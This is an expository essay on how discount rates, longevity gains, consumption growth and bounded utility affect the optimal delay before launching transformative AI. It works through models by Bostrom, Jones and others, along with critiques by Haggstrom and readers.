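All three answers favour waiting, but the longest delay is about five times the shortest. The pattern can reverse if AI lengthens lives.

The experts in Drupp and colleagues' survey agreed much more closely about the overall discount rate, which applies to money. The median recommendation was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable, although individual recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule, so their overall rates cannot be split neatly into ρ and a growth term. Two experts could both recommend 2% even if only one thought that later welfare counts fully. The title of a later study describes the same kind of agreement between disciplines: *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

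For AI, the experts' reasons for choosing 2% matter more than their agreement on it. Someone who chose 2% entirely because of expected growth should not discount years of life at all, apart from the hazard, while someone who chose it because of impatience should discount them at nearly the full rate. The experts were also thinking about public projects, and might have answered differently if asked about human extinction.

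### Endless postponement at a rate of zero

Complete patience causes a problem if the future has no end. In the 1960s the economist Tjalling Koopmans studied how a planner could rank streams of consumption that last forever. He required that the ranking be continuous, so that tiny changes in a stream never cause a sudden jump in its rank, and that a stream rank higher than another if it is better at some time and never worse. He proved that any ranking that meets both conditions must show some impatience. Koopmans did not welcome the result, since he preferred to treat generations equally.

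Arrow restates the difficulty using an example in which only the first generation can invest. Each unit it gives up produces a small benefit every year forever. Without time preference, the infinite total gain outweighs the finite loss, so for any sacrifice short of everything, a larger one would be better.

A launch date can behave in the same way. In the simple model, the launch risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls to zero when the welfare discount rate is zero, and steady progress never lowers the risk that far. Another year of waiting always sacrifices a finite amount of welfare and makes an infinite future slightly safer. But a planner who reasons like this every year never launches, and humanity stays at its present quality of life forever, which is worse than launching at any time after the risk becomes reasonably low.

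Ramsey avoided the problem in his theory of saving by assuming a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. He then minimised the total shortfall from Bliss, which can be finite even over an endless future. This method fails for a launch that might kill everyone, because even a tiny chance of an infinite shortfall makes the expected shortfall infinite.

Even a very small discount rate limits how long it is best to wait. Under the assumptions in the table above, the best delay is 30 years at a welfare discount rate of 0.1%, 53 years at 0.01% and 76 years at 0.001%. Each tenfold cut in the rate adds only about 23 years, because by then safety research has removed nearly all of the risk. A fixed end to the future also limits the delay. If humanity will last a million years, the best delay is about 99 years even without discounting.

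These delays assume that research keeps removing about a tenth of the remaining risk every year for decades. If progress slows to almost nothing after twenty years, even a very patient planner has little reason to wait much longer, unless the remaining risk is so high that it is better never to launch.

### Impatience that changes as the date approaches

The analysis so far assumes that a planner discounts at the same rate however far away a benefit is. Ramsey made this assumption because generations with the same kind of preferences could otherwise disagree about what to do. Suppose people in 1928 discounted the next fifty years at a high rate and later years at a low one. They would use the low rate to compare enjoyments in 2000 with enjoyments in 2050, but people alive in 2000 would use the high rate for the same comparison.

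Many people seem to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Psychologists and economists often describe this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a benefit t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). If k is 10%, the yearly discount rate is 10% for the immediate future, 5% for benefits ten years away and 1% for benefits ninety years away. Bostrom gives the example of someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain the hesitation.

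He warns that the same thing could happen with AI. Each time the launch date arrives, people think "not today" and set a new one.

Suppose people give full weight to the current year and half weight to every later year. Launching transformative AI lowers welfare by 6 units in the year it happens, through disruption and immediate danger, and adds 10 units in later years. Launching this year is worth −6 + (10 / 2) = −1, so people refuse. Launching next year is worth (−6 + 10) / 2 = 2, so they plan to do it then. A year later they face the same numbers and postpone again, so they never launch, even though every year they sincerely intend to do so the next year.

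The reversal can also go the other way, when waiting brings the immediate loss. Suppose another year's delay loses 6 units of welfare during that year, while the extra safety adds 10 units later. Today people approve of a delay that begins next year, because it is worth 2 to them, but when the year comes the delay is worth −1 and they launch. A government with these preferences could promise to pause at some future danger point and abandon the pause on reaching it. Hyperbolic discounting therefore weakens any plan whose losses come before its gains, whether the plan is to launch or to wait.

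Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are irrational. Craig Callender defends them. Replying to him in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene accepts that a changing discount rate is permissible if discounting is permissible at all, but he thinks the rational standard is not to discount. Mogensen argues that it is unreasonable to demand consistency over time from a society, because its later members are different people with different loyalties. He needs this reply because discounting for kinship also requires a declining rate.

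Repeated postponement doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. Bostrom points out that the people who control the launch might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so prefer to wait a few decades. By then, a new group in the same position may have replaced them. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that is free to choose the date.

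## Longer lives: when impatience favours a longer wait

A higher discount rate always makes the best launch date earlier in the simple launch model, but often makes it later in Bostrom's 2026 model, which allows for longer lives and counts only people who already exist.

### A model with two death rates

Everyone in the model has the same yearly chance of dying. Before launch this chance, m0, is 1/40, or 2.5%, so people live another 40 years on average. Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. The yearly chance of dying, m1, falls to 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, so people live another 1,400 years on average.

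Suppose people had to launch AI now or never, and did not discount later years. Launching would raise their life expectancy at any launch risk below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, compared with 40 without AI. If AI raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%. Using a different model, the economist Charles Jones also finds that longer lives greatly increase the risk worth accepting.

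The 2.5% death rate plays the same role as the catastrophe hazard in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Like the threatened government in that model, a planner who counts only existing people should accept a higher launch risk than humanity as a whole should.

When waiting is possible, launch risk starts at p0 and falls at the continuous rate s. Yearly safety progress of 10% corresponds to an s of 0.105, and progress of 1% to an s of 0.01005. The discount rate here is pure time preference, ρ, alone. If life after launch is longer but no better from year to year, the best wait is

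t* = (1/s) × ln(p0(m0 + ρ + s) / (m0 − m1))

and people should launch now if the formula gives a negative number. Put differently, they should wait until launch risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + s)

With 10% yearly progress and no discounting, p* is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or about 19%. A launch risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. A 3% discount rate lowers p* to 15%, and the risk then takes 11.3 years to reach it.

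One reader worried that the model would never let anyone launch, since people who repeated the calculation a year later would again find that they should wait. But the rule sets a level of risk, and the risk keeps falling. Someone who repeats the calculation three years into the wait finds that the remaining wait is three years shorter. (Hyperbolic discounting could still cause endless postponement.)

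The table gives the best waits from Bostrom's paper for several starting points.

| Starting risk | Yearly safety progress | No discounting | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
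| 50% | 1% | launch now | 3.0 years | 29.1 years | 55.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 49.7 years | 75.8 years | 102.5 years |

Discounting has little effect on when to launch if safety research is fast, because most of the danger disappears within a few years. The effect is large when research is slow: with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, people who don't discount should launch immediately, while people who discount at 3% should wait 29 years.

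The longest waits in the table are close to never launching, because only 15% of the people counted in the model are still alive after 75.8 years at a death rate of 2.5%. If safety research makes no progress and the risk is 50%, never launching is optimal in the model at a 3% discount rate, but launching at once is optimal at 1.5% or zero.

### Why impatient people wait longer

The case with a 50% risk and 1% progress shows the effect of discounting. Delaying the launch by a year lowers the launch risk by half a percentage point, which makes a person slightly more likely to have a long life. They may also gain a year of life if the launch would have killed them. But they may die of ordinary causes in the meantime and so miss a launch that would have succeeded.

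The table measures each effect in years of life, discounted to the present.

| Effect of waiting one more year | No discounting | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower launch risk | +7.0 | +0.16 |
| A year of life that a failed launch would have taken | +0.5 | +0.50 |
| Ordinary deaths that a successful launch would have prevented | −17.0 | −0.40 |
| Total | −9.5 | +0.27 |

Without discounting, a successful launch is worth 1,400 years to each person, and half a year more or less before the launch hardly matters. At a 3% discount rate, those 1,400 years have a present value of about 33 years. The first and third effects shrink by the same factor because both depend on how much a long life is worth, but the coming year still counts in full. An impatient person therefore cares more about being alive next year, relative to the centuries they might miss.

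The exact length of those later lives matters much less. If people lived for a million years after launch instead of 1,400, the undiscounted wait at 50% risk and 10% progress would fall from 9.4 years to 9.1. But if life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a wait of about 19.5 years, because people who died during the wait would lose less.

### When life after launch is also better

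People might hope for a better life after launch as well as a longer one. Let q be the value of a year after a successful launch divided by the value of a year before it, so q = 2 means life becomes twice as good, which corresponds to w = 0.5 in the simple model. If life does improve, waiting has another drawback, because people spend more time at the lower quality of life.

In Bostrom's Appendix C, the launch risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile becomes

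p* = (m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/q) / (m0 + ρ + s)

With q = 2, 50% starting risk and 10% progress, a discount rate of 3% gives a p* of 25% and a wait of 6.7 years. If life were longer but no better (q = 1), the wait would be 11.3 years. Further improvements in quality of life shorten the wait by less and less. At q = 10 the wait is 4.1 years. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, people should still wait about 3.6 years, since they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

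Bostrom points out that discounting now lengthens the wait when life only becomes longer, and shortens it when life becomes sufficiently better. He doesn't give a formula for the point where the effect reverses. The derivation below is not in his paper, but it uses only the model in his appendix.

Count a year of present life as one unit. If people wait another year, they get one unit during that year, whereas launching would have given them q units with probability 1 − p. The immediate effect of waiting is therefore

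1 − q(1 − p)

Waiting also changes the chance of enjoying all the later years. Lower launch risk raises that chance by sp, while additional ordinary deaths reduce it by (1 − p)(m0 − m1). If V is the discounted value of life after a successful launch, the later effect is

V × (sp − (1 − p)(m0 − m1))

where V = q / (m1 + ρ). At the best launch date, the immediate and later effects add up to zero. A higher discount rate lowers V, which shrinks the later effect and leaves the immediate one unchanged. So if waiting makes the coming year worse, discounting brings the launch forward, and if waiting makes the coming year better, discounting puts it back.

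The direction changes where both effects are zero. The immediate effect is zero when 1 − p = 1/q. Putting that into the later effect and setting it to zero gives

q = 1 + (m0 − m1) / s

A higher ρ shortens the wait if q is above this value and lengthens it if q is below. Neither the starting risk nor the discount rate appears in this condition, but the speed of safety research matters a great deal.

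| Yearly safety progress | Discounting shortens the wait if life after launch is better by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.23 |
| 1% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 25 |

If AI did not reduce death rates, m0 − m1 would be zero and the condition would be q > 1. Discounting would then shorten the wait whenever AI improved life at all, as in the simple launch model.

### Two cases in which life becomes twice as good

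With q = 2, the condition implies that a higher discount rate should shorten the wait at 10% yearly progress, where the switching value is 1.23, and lengthen it at 1% progress, where the switching value is 3.4. Bostrom's tables show both effects. For a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, the wait falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%. For a starting risk of 80% and 1% progress, it rises from 21.9 to 27.1 and then 31.4 years at the same discount rates.

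The next table adds the undiscounted waits, which follow from the formula for p*, and compares three values of q.

| Value of a year after launch (q) | 50% risk, 10% progress: no discounting | 50% risk, 10% progress: ρ = 3% | 80% risk, 1% progress: no discounting | 80% risk, 1% progress: ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 2 | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 12.9 years | 27.1 years |
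| 10 | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 11.7 years | 2.6 months |

Without discounting, the quality of life after launch has little effect on the wait, because the length of that life already makes the gain so large. Quality matters much more at a 3% discount rate. When research is slow and the starting risk is 80%, that rate makes the wait five times as long if life gets no better, but nearly eliminates it if life becomes ten times as good.

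Impatience can favour a longer wait because the losses from waiting fall at different dates. People who die during the wait lose years that mostly lie in the distant future, so an impatient person gives those losses little weight. People who survive the wait live less well than they could have, and they feel that loss at once.

Launching makes the coming year better only if the risk is low enough. At 10% yearly progress and q = 2, patient people wait until the risk falls to 19%. Launching then offers an 81% chance of a life twice as good, or 1.62 units in the first year, compared with one unit from waiting. Impatient people want that improvement sooner and will accept a higher risk to get it. At 1% progress, patient people launch at a risk of 70%, because safety improves so slowly that too many people would die during a longer wait. Launching then offers only 0.59 units in the first year,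 so impatient people prefer to wait longer.

A person therefore can't tell from their impatience alone whether they should support a pause. They also need to estimate how fast safety research reduces the danger and how much better life would be after a successful launch.

### Diminishing value and a burst of safety progress

The calculations so far treat a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40 years. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom represents this by raising each person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling the total then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable.

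This makes people more cautious. With q = 2 and a 3% discount rate, the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years at 50% risk and 10% progress, and from 27 to 32 years at 80% risk and 1% progress. In some cases where people should have launched at once, they should now wait, such as for 4.4 years at 50% risk and 1% progress.

Safety research may also speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can study the system and use it in their work. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available from the start, and research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% for another year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. With diminishing value included and the discount rate still at 3%, the best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is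 80% or more.

These pauses end exactly when research slows down, so changing the discount rate often doesn't change their length. With a starting risk of 50%, q = 2 and no diminishing value, the formula for p* gives a pause of 1.3 years at every discount rate from zero to 5%. People who disagree about ρ could still agree on such a pause, as long as they expect the same burst of progress.

The burst is also why Bostrom recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would normally be five years away, safety progress until then is 5% a year and the starting risk is 20%, the best choice in his model is to develop AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The launch would then come 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been available. This advice depends on the pause taking place, because a government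 that sped up development and then failed to stop would give up the safety progress of the early years without getting the burst meant to replace it.

### If medicine lengthens lives without AI

Several readers objected that AI might not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom considers a medical breakthrough that reduces the death rate to 1/1,400 before launch, though he doesn't estimate how likely it is. If AGI is already available and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause then rises from 6.3 to 18 years at a 3% discount rate, and at 1.5% it is 33.8 years.

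Here the higher discount rate leads to the shorter wait, as the switching condition predicts. When death rates are the same before and after launch, people lose no extra years by waiting and only miss the better quality of life, so impatience favours launching sooner.

In his replies to readers, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that it had been slow. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late. He adds in the paper that new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. Even so, someone using his tables who expects a breakthrough within twenty years should choose a longer wait than the tables suggest, and should expect a higher discount rate to shorten that wait.

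### A constant death rate for everyone

A yearly death rate of 2.5% among eight billion people would mean 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8%. The model gets the average remaining lifespan roughly right but puts too many deaths in the first years, when most people alive today are still young.

This makes short waits look worse than they are. With a death rate of 0.8%, no discounting and 10% yearly safety progress, waiting would be worthwhile until the launch risk fell to about 6%, instead of 19%. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so for waits of a decade or two the right figure lies in between.

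The lower death rate also makes discounting less likely to lengthen the wait. At 1% yearly progress, discounting would shorten the wait if q were above about 1.7, instead of 3.4. It would therefore shorten the wait for a person who expects life to become twice as good, whereas in the earlier example it lengthened that wait from 13 to 27 years.

Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time left or less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the optimal wait.

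His formula also implies that impatience can lengthen the best wait for older people while shortening it for younger ones. Suppose life after launch is 1.5 times as good, the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year. For someone who can expect to live another ten years, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the best wait from about four months to eight. For someone with sixty years left, it shortens the wait from 12.6 years to 10.1. The older person is much more likely to die before launch, so ordinary deaths make up more of what they lose by waiting, and discounting reduces that part of the loss.

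### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises the paper for reducing people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives. He argues that most people also care about other things, including future generations, and he doubts that they would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

This is a guess about public opinion, but if it is right, the adjustment for diminishing value falls far short of explaining it. Without discounting, the exponent on life-years would have to fall from 0.74 to about 0.003 before someone with 40 years left would refuse a 1% risk of death for the sake of 1,000 years, and extra years would then be worth almost nothing. It seems more likely that people who refused would be thinking about something the model omits, such as their children, or would not believe the offer.

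Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the online discussion of the paper, noting that people want the world not to end and their children to be happy. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that concern for children favours a longer wait but concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

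Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. When a reader complained that the surgical comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that an analysis can help people decide without settling who should make the decision. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a launch by a company or government that has never asked the people whose lives are at risk.

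### Is a 97% chance of extinction like killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that launch risk can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader concluded that the now-or-never model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies exactly like the certain death of 97% of people, while the other 3% go on to live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because in the second the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

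Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not whether such a risk is acceptable. The simplest model leaves out diminishing value and fairness between people. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected outcomes are the same. He also said that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

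The reader answered that the models with waiting can also recommend launching at a high risk. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 5% a year and no discounting, the best launch date comes when the risk is still 32%. A discount rate of 3% lowers this to 23% if life after launch is no better, which is still equivalent to killing nearly two billion people. The comparison shows how much the recommendation depends on using expected life-years as the only measure, though it does not refute the arithmetic.

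### People who do not exist yet

The most serious limitation of the result is that it leaves out future people. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for haste while keeping a modest position to retreat to, that he was only working out what one moral view, the person-affecting view, implies. Bostrom says he would not endorse that view all things considered. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each have some influence on the decision, in a "moral parliament", and says it is worth knowing what each implies.

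Even a small concession to future generations lengthens the recommended wait considerably. Another reader reran the undiscounted model assuming people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait would cut launch risk from about 19% to 6% and each person's life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008. In this case, launching many years after the best date for existing people is only slightly worse for them and far safer for everyone else.

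Counting future people fully also removes the reason discounting can lengthen the wait. Because new people replace those who die, the effect of m0 − m1 disappears, and a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch whenever life afterwards would be better. An impatient planner who cares only about people alive today may want to wait decades for a safer launch. An equally impatient planner who also counts future people would launch sooner than a patient planner who counts them.

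## Growth: discounting benefits that go to richer people

Besides lengthening lives, transformative AI might make people much richer. The growth term of the Ramsey rule, ηg, accounts for richer people gaining less from each extra dollar. At the growth rates some people expect from AI, this term would make up nearly all of the consumption discount rate.

### Where the growth term comes from

Suppose that an extra dollar raises a person's welfare in proportion to c^(−η), where c is their yearly consumption. Doubling their consumption then divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^η. If consumption grows at a continuous rate g, people are e^(gt) times as rich after t years, and an extra dollar does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as it does today. Welfare at that date is itself discounted at the rate d, so the present value of the dollar is

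e^(−ηgt) × e^(−dt) = e^(−(d + ηg)t)

The discount rate for money, r, is therefore d + ηg.

The choice of η is partly ethical. At η = 2, taking a dollar from someone to help a person half as rich is worthwhile even if nearly three quarters of it is lost. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, point out that η also has to represent people's dislike of risk and their willingness to move consumption from one year to another, which helps explain why estimates differ. Economists often consider values between 1 and 4 appropriate. Stern's review of climate change used 1, and several of his critics preferred 2 or more.

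Forecasts of g under AI differ even more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates come to about 0.12% of additional output a year over ten years, which would hardly change the discount rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. The next table shows the growth term at 2%, 10% and 30%. Its last column assumes η = 1.5 and a welfare discount rate of 1.1%.

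| Growth per year (g) | ηg if η = 1 | ηg if η = 1.5 | ηg if η = 2 | Present value of $100 in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | $66 |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% | $20 |
| 30% | 30% | 45% | 60% | $1 |

A very high discount rate can overstate the case for hurrying. In the simple launch model, a rate of 21% would make a one-year delay appear to destroy 19% of the value of AI's benefits. But the rate is that high only because people would soon be so rich that more consumption would do little for them, so they would lose less by going without it for a year.

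### When the decision changes the growth rate

The Ramsey rule gives the value of an extra dollar on a growth path that the project doesn't change. This works for a road, because the economy will grow at much the same rate whether or not anyone builds it. A successful AI launch changes the growth path, so there are two growth rates to choose from, one with the launch and one without.

If η = 2, d = 1%, and consumption grows forever at 2% a year without AI or 10% a year with it, the discount rate is 5% on the slow path and 21% on the fast one. At 5%, the extra consumption from launching AI now rather than never has an infinite present value, because it eventually grows at about 10% a year, which is faster than the discount rate. At 21%, it is worth only 3.8 years of today's consumption. The actual gain in welfare is the difference between total welfare on the two paths. It is equivalent to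 24 years of today's consumption, with each dollar valued at what one extra dollar is worth today.

Dietz and Hepburn call a project non-marginal if it is too large for this kind of pricing. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of the curve that relates welfare to consumption, and multiplying that slope by the size of a gain gives the right answer only while the curve is nearly straight. If η = 1, this overvalues a 10% gain in consumption by about 5%. The error could be far larger for AI. After thirty years in the example above, people are 11 times as rich with AI as without it. With η = 2, using the value of a dollar on the slow path overvalues that year's gain by a factor of 11, and using its value on the fast path undervalues the gain by the same factor.

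The mistake is common in climate economics. Dietz and Hepburn cite a review of 103 estimates of the benefit of cutting carbon emissions, 62 of which fixed the discount rate without considering whether the cuts would alter growth. They used a standard climate model to value a programme that would hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. With η = 0.5 and welfare discounted at 1%, ordinary discounting misstated the programme's value by about $25 trillion, or 30%. With η = 1, it made the programme look harmful when it was slightly beneficial on two of the three growth paths they tried. They found similar errors for a dam in Laos whose construction cost about a tenth of the country's yearly consumption.

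The remedy is to leave r out of the calculation. The analyst works out how much people would consume each year with and without the delay, converts each year's consumption into welfare, discounts the welfare at d and compares the totals.

### A ceiling on what consumption can add

Comparing a delay with extinction requires a value for being alive at all, as well as a value for extra consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula that provides both. For η above 1, a year of life at consumption c has the welfare

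u(c) = ū − c^(1−η) / (η − 1)

As consumption grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and welfare approaches ū, which it can never exceed. Economists call this bounded utility.

Jones sets the ceiling using what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. Their choices imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption is 1 and η = 2, the formula becomes

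u(c) = 7 − 1/c

so a year of life is worth 6 units today and can never be worth more than 7. Doubling everyone's consumption adds half a unit. Infinite consumption adds one unit, which makes life only a sixth better than it is now, whereas extinction takes away all six units and everything that growth would have added. Jones therefore finds that people should accept much less extinction risk for the sake of growth if η is 2 than if it is 1, where welfare has no ceiling.

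Because the ceiling applies to consumption within a year and does not limit the value of additional years, longer lives can justify risks that greater wealth cannot.

### The loss from a one-year delay

The following calculation is not in Jones's paper but uses his formula with η = 2. Consumption grows at 2% a year until launch and at 10% for ever afterwards. The population stays the same size, with new people replacing those who die, and AI does not change how long anyone lives. Ignoring launch risk for the moment, total welfare from launching now is

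7/d − 1/(d + 0.10)

which is 700 − 9.1 = 690.9 units at a welfare discount rate of 1%. Launching a year later reduces the total by

(1 − e^(−(d + 0.02))) × (1/(d + 0.02) − 1/(d + 0.10))

The second bracket is the whole gain from launching now rather than never, the 24 units found earlier. The first bracket is the share of that gain lost by delaying one year. At d = 1%, this share is about 3%. It is larger than d because ordinary growth continues during the wait, and AI adds less to the welfare of people who are already richer. The loss is 0.72 units, or 0.10% of total welfare.

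The table shows the same calculation for other discount rates and for faster growth. It also shows a case in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich, and one with η = 1, where there is no ceiling.

| Welfare discount rate (d) | η = 2, growth of 10% after launch | η = 2, growth of 30% | η = 2, infinite consumption at once | η = 1, growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
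| 1% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.14% | 0.50% |
| 2% | 0.19% | 0.25% | 0.28% | 0.72% |
| 7% | 0.48% | 0.74% | 0.96% | 1.04% |

When launch risk is already close to zero, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by roughly these percentages, measured in percentage points. At d = 1% and growth of 10%, that is a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is around 5%, a fall of about 0.06 points is enough, because waiting also gives people a year of life that a failed launch would have taken.

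An analyst who counted only consumption, discounted at the fast-growth rate of 21%, would reach a very different verdict. The consumption lost through a year's delay has a present value of 0.66 years of today's consumption, close to the true loss of 0.72, because a one-year delay lowers consumption at each later date by only about 8%. For a ten-year delay, the method captures only half of the true loss. It understates the loss from extinction far more, since all future consumption has a present value of 9.1 years of today's consumption, compared with 691 for the welfare of the people who would have enjoyed it. The analyst would therefore conclude that a year's delay loses 7% of everything at stake, and would reject it unless it cut extinction risk by about seven percentage points, some seventy times the correct figure.

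The curvature η matters more here than the discount rate d. At d = 1%, raising η from 1 to 3 cuts the loss from a year's delay from 0.50% to 0.06%. That is a larger change than raising d from 1% to 7% produces at η = 2. Anyone who thinks extra wealth soon stops improving people's lives should therefore be quite willing to wait, even if they are impatient.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With the same ceiling of 7, a year's delay at d = 1% reduces total welfare by 0.21% for people who consume half the US average, and by 0.43% for those who consume a quarter of it. The formula is unreliable much below that level, because it assigns no value to a year of life once consumption falls to a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700. A large part of the world's population lives on less, and they would not agree that their lives have no value. A planner who counts everyone should expect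 the loss from delay to be higher than the American figure, but this formula cannot determine how much higher.

### The price of a year of life

Since richer people value an extra dollar less, they will pay more for the same improvement in their chance of staying alive. The money value of a year of life is the welfare it contains divided by the welfare value of an extra dollar, or u(c) / c^(−η). As income grows, the value of an extra dollar falls at the rate ηg, so the money value of a year of life rises at that rate or slightly faster. With η = 2 and 2% growth, it initially rises by 4.3% a year. The extra 0.3 percentage points arise because a year of life is slightly better at higher consumption.

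The rising price therefore offsets the growth term in r, so the effective discount rate on future lives is about d no matter how fast the economy grows.

The table shows what happens if the analyst leaves the price unchanged. The example is a year of life thirty years from now, with a price today of $240,000 (six times $40,000), η = 2 and d = 1%.

| Growth per year | Consumption after thirty years | Money value of a year of life then | Discount rate for money (r) | Present value | Present value if the price stays at $240,000 |
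|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $73,000 | $860,000 | 5% | $191,000 | $54,000 |
| 10% | $803,000 | $112 million | 21% | $206,000 | $440 |

The second row values a year of life at $112 million, which is more than anyone in that row could pay. The figure means that someone consuming $803,000 a year would give up about $11,000, or 1.4% of their annual consumption, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a year of life.

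In the last column, growth counts against future people twice, once correctly because an extra dollar does them less good, and again wrongly because the analyst treats their lives as if they were dollars. At 10% growth, this makes a year of life in thirty years look about 470 times less valuable than it is. An evaluation of AI delay that made this mistake would undervalue both the lives that a safer launch might save and those that medical advances from AI might save. It would usually undervalue the safer launch by more, because extinction would also take the lives of people in the distant future. Some governments avoid the problem by using a lower discount rate for health than for money.

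### What AI should do to interest rates

Ordinary savers face a version of the planner's problem. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people have little reason to save if they expect to be either far richer or dead in a few years. In both cases fewer people would want to lend and more would want to borrow, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, with η = 1 and pure time preference of 1%, the real interest rate would be 31%.

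When *AGI and the EMH* (2023) first made this argument, real interest rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low. The paper concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Chow and colleagues tested the link by comparing interest rates with professional growth forecasts in dozens of countries. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth over the next ten years, real rates were on average about half a point higher. The relationship was consistent, but expected growth never explained more than about a quarter of the variation in rates. A response of half a point would imply an η of about 0.5, at which welfare has no upper limit. But errors in measuring growth expectations could make the response look weaker than it is, and a planner's view of inequality need not match how investors respond to growth.

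The 31% figure also assumes that everyone is certain. If they are not, rates might move very little. For example, if investors think there is a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in ten years, and η = 2, the yield on a thirty-year inflation-protected bond should rise by only 0.7 percentage points. A 20% chance of human extinction before the bond pays out would raise the yield by about the same amount, because a dollar is worth almost nothing to investors in either outcome. Investors could therefore take AI very seriously and still move yields no more than an ordinary change in government borrowing might.

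Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that rates could fall if AI made future consumption much less predictable, since people save more when they fear hard times. They also note that new kinds of goods might keep an extra dollar valuable no matter how rich people become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If new goods had this effect, ηg would be close to zero. Welfare would also have no ceiling, so a delay would lose more welfare than the calculation with η = 2 implies.

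The economist Caleb Maresca has built one model in which transformative AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who are wealthy when AI arrives will control more of it. People therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In the later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, and people who hold safe bonds may become poorer as AI replaces their labour.

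Unequal gains matter to a planner as well as to investors. Suppose half the population's consumption grows at 10% a year and the other half's at 2%. Over thirty years, average consumption grows at 8% a year, which with η = 2 suggests a growth term of 16%. But the value of an extra dollar given to a randomly chosen person falls at only 6.3% a year, because the dollar still does a lot of good if it goes to someone in the slower-growing half.

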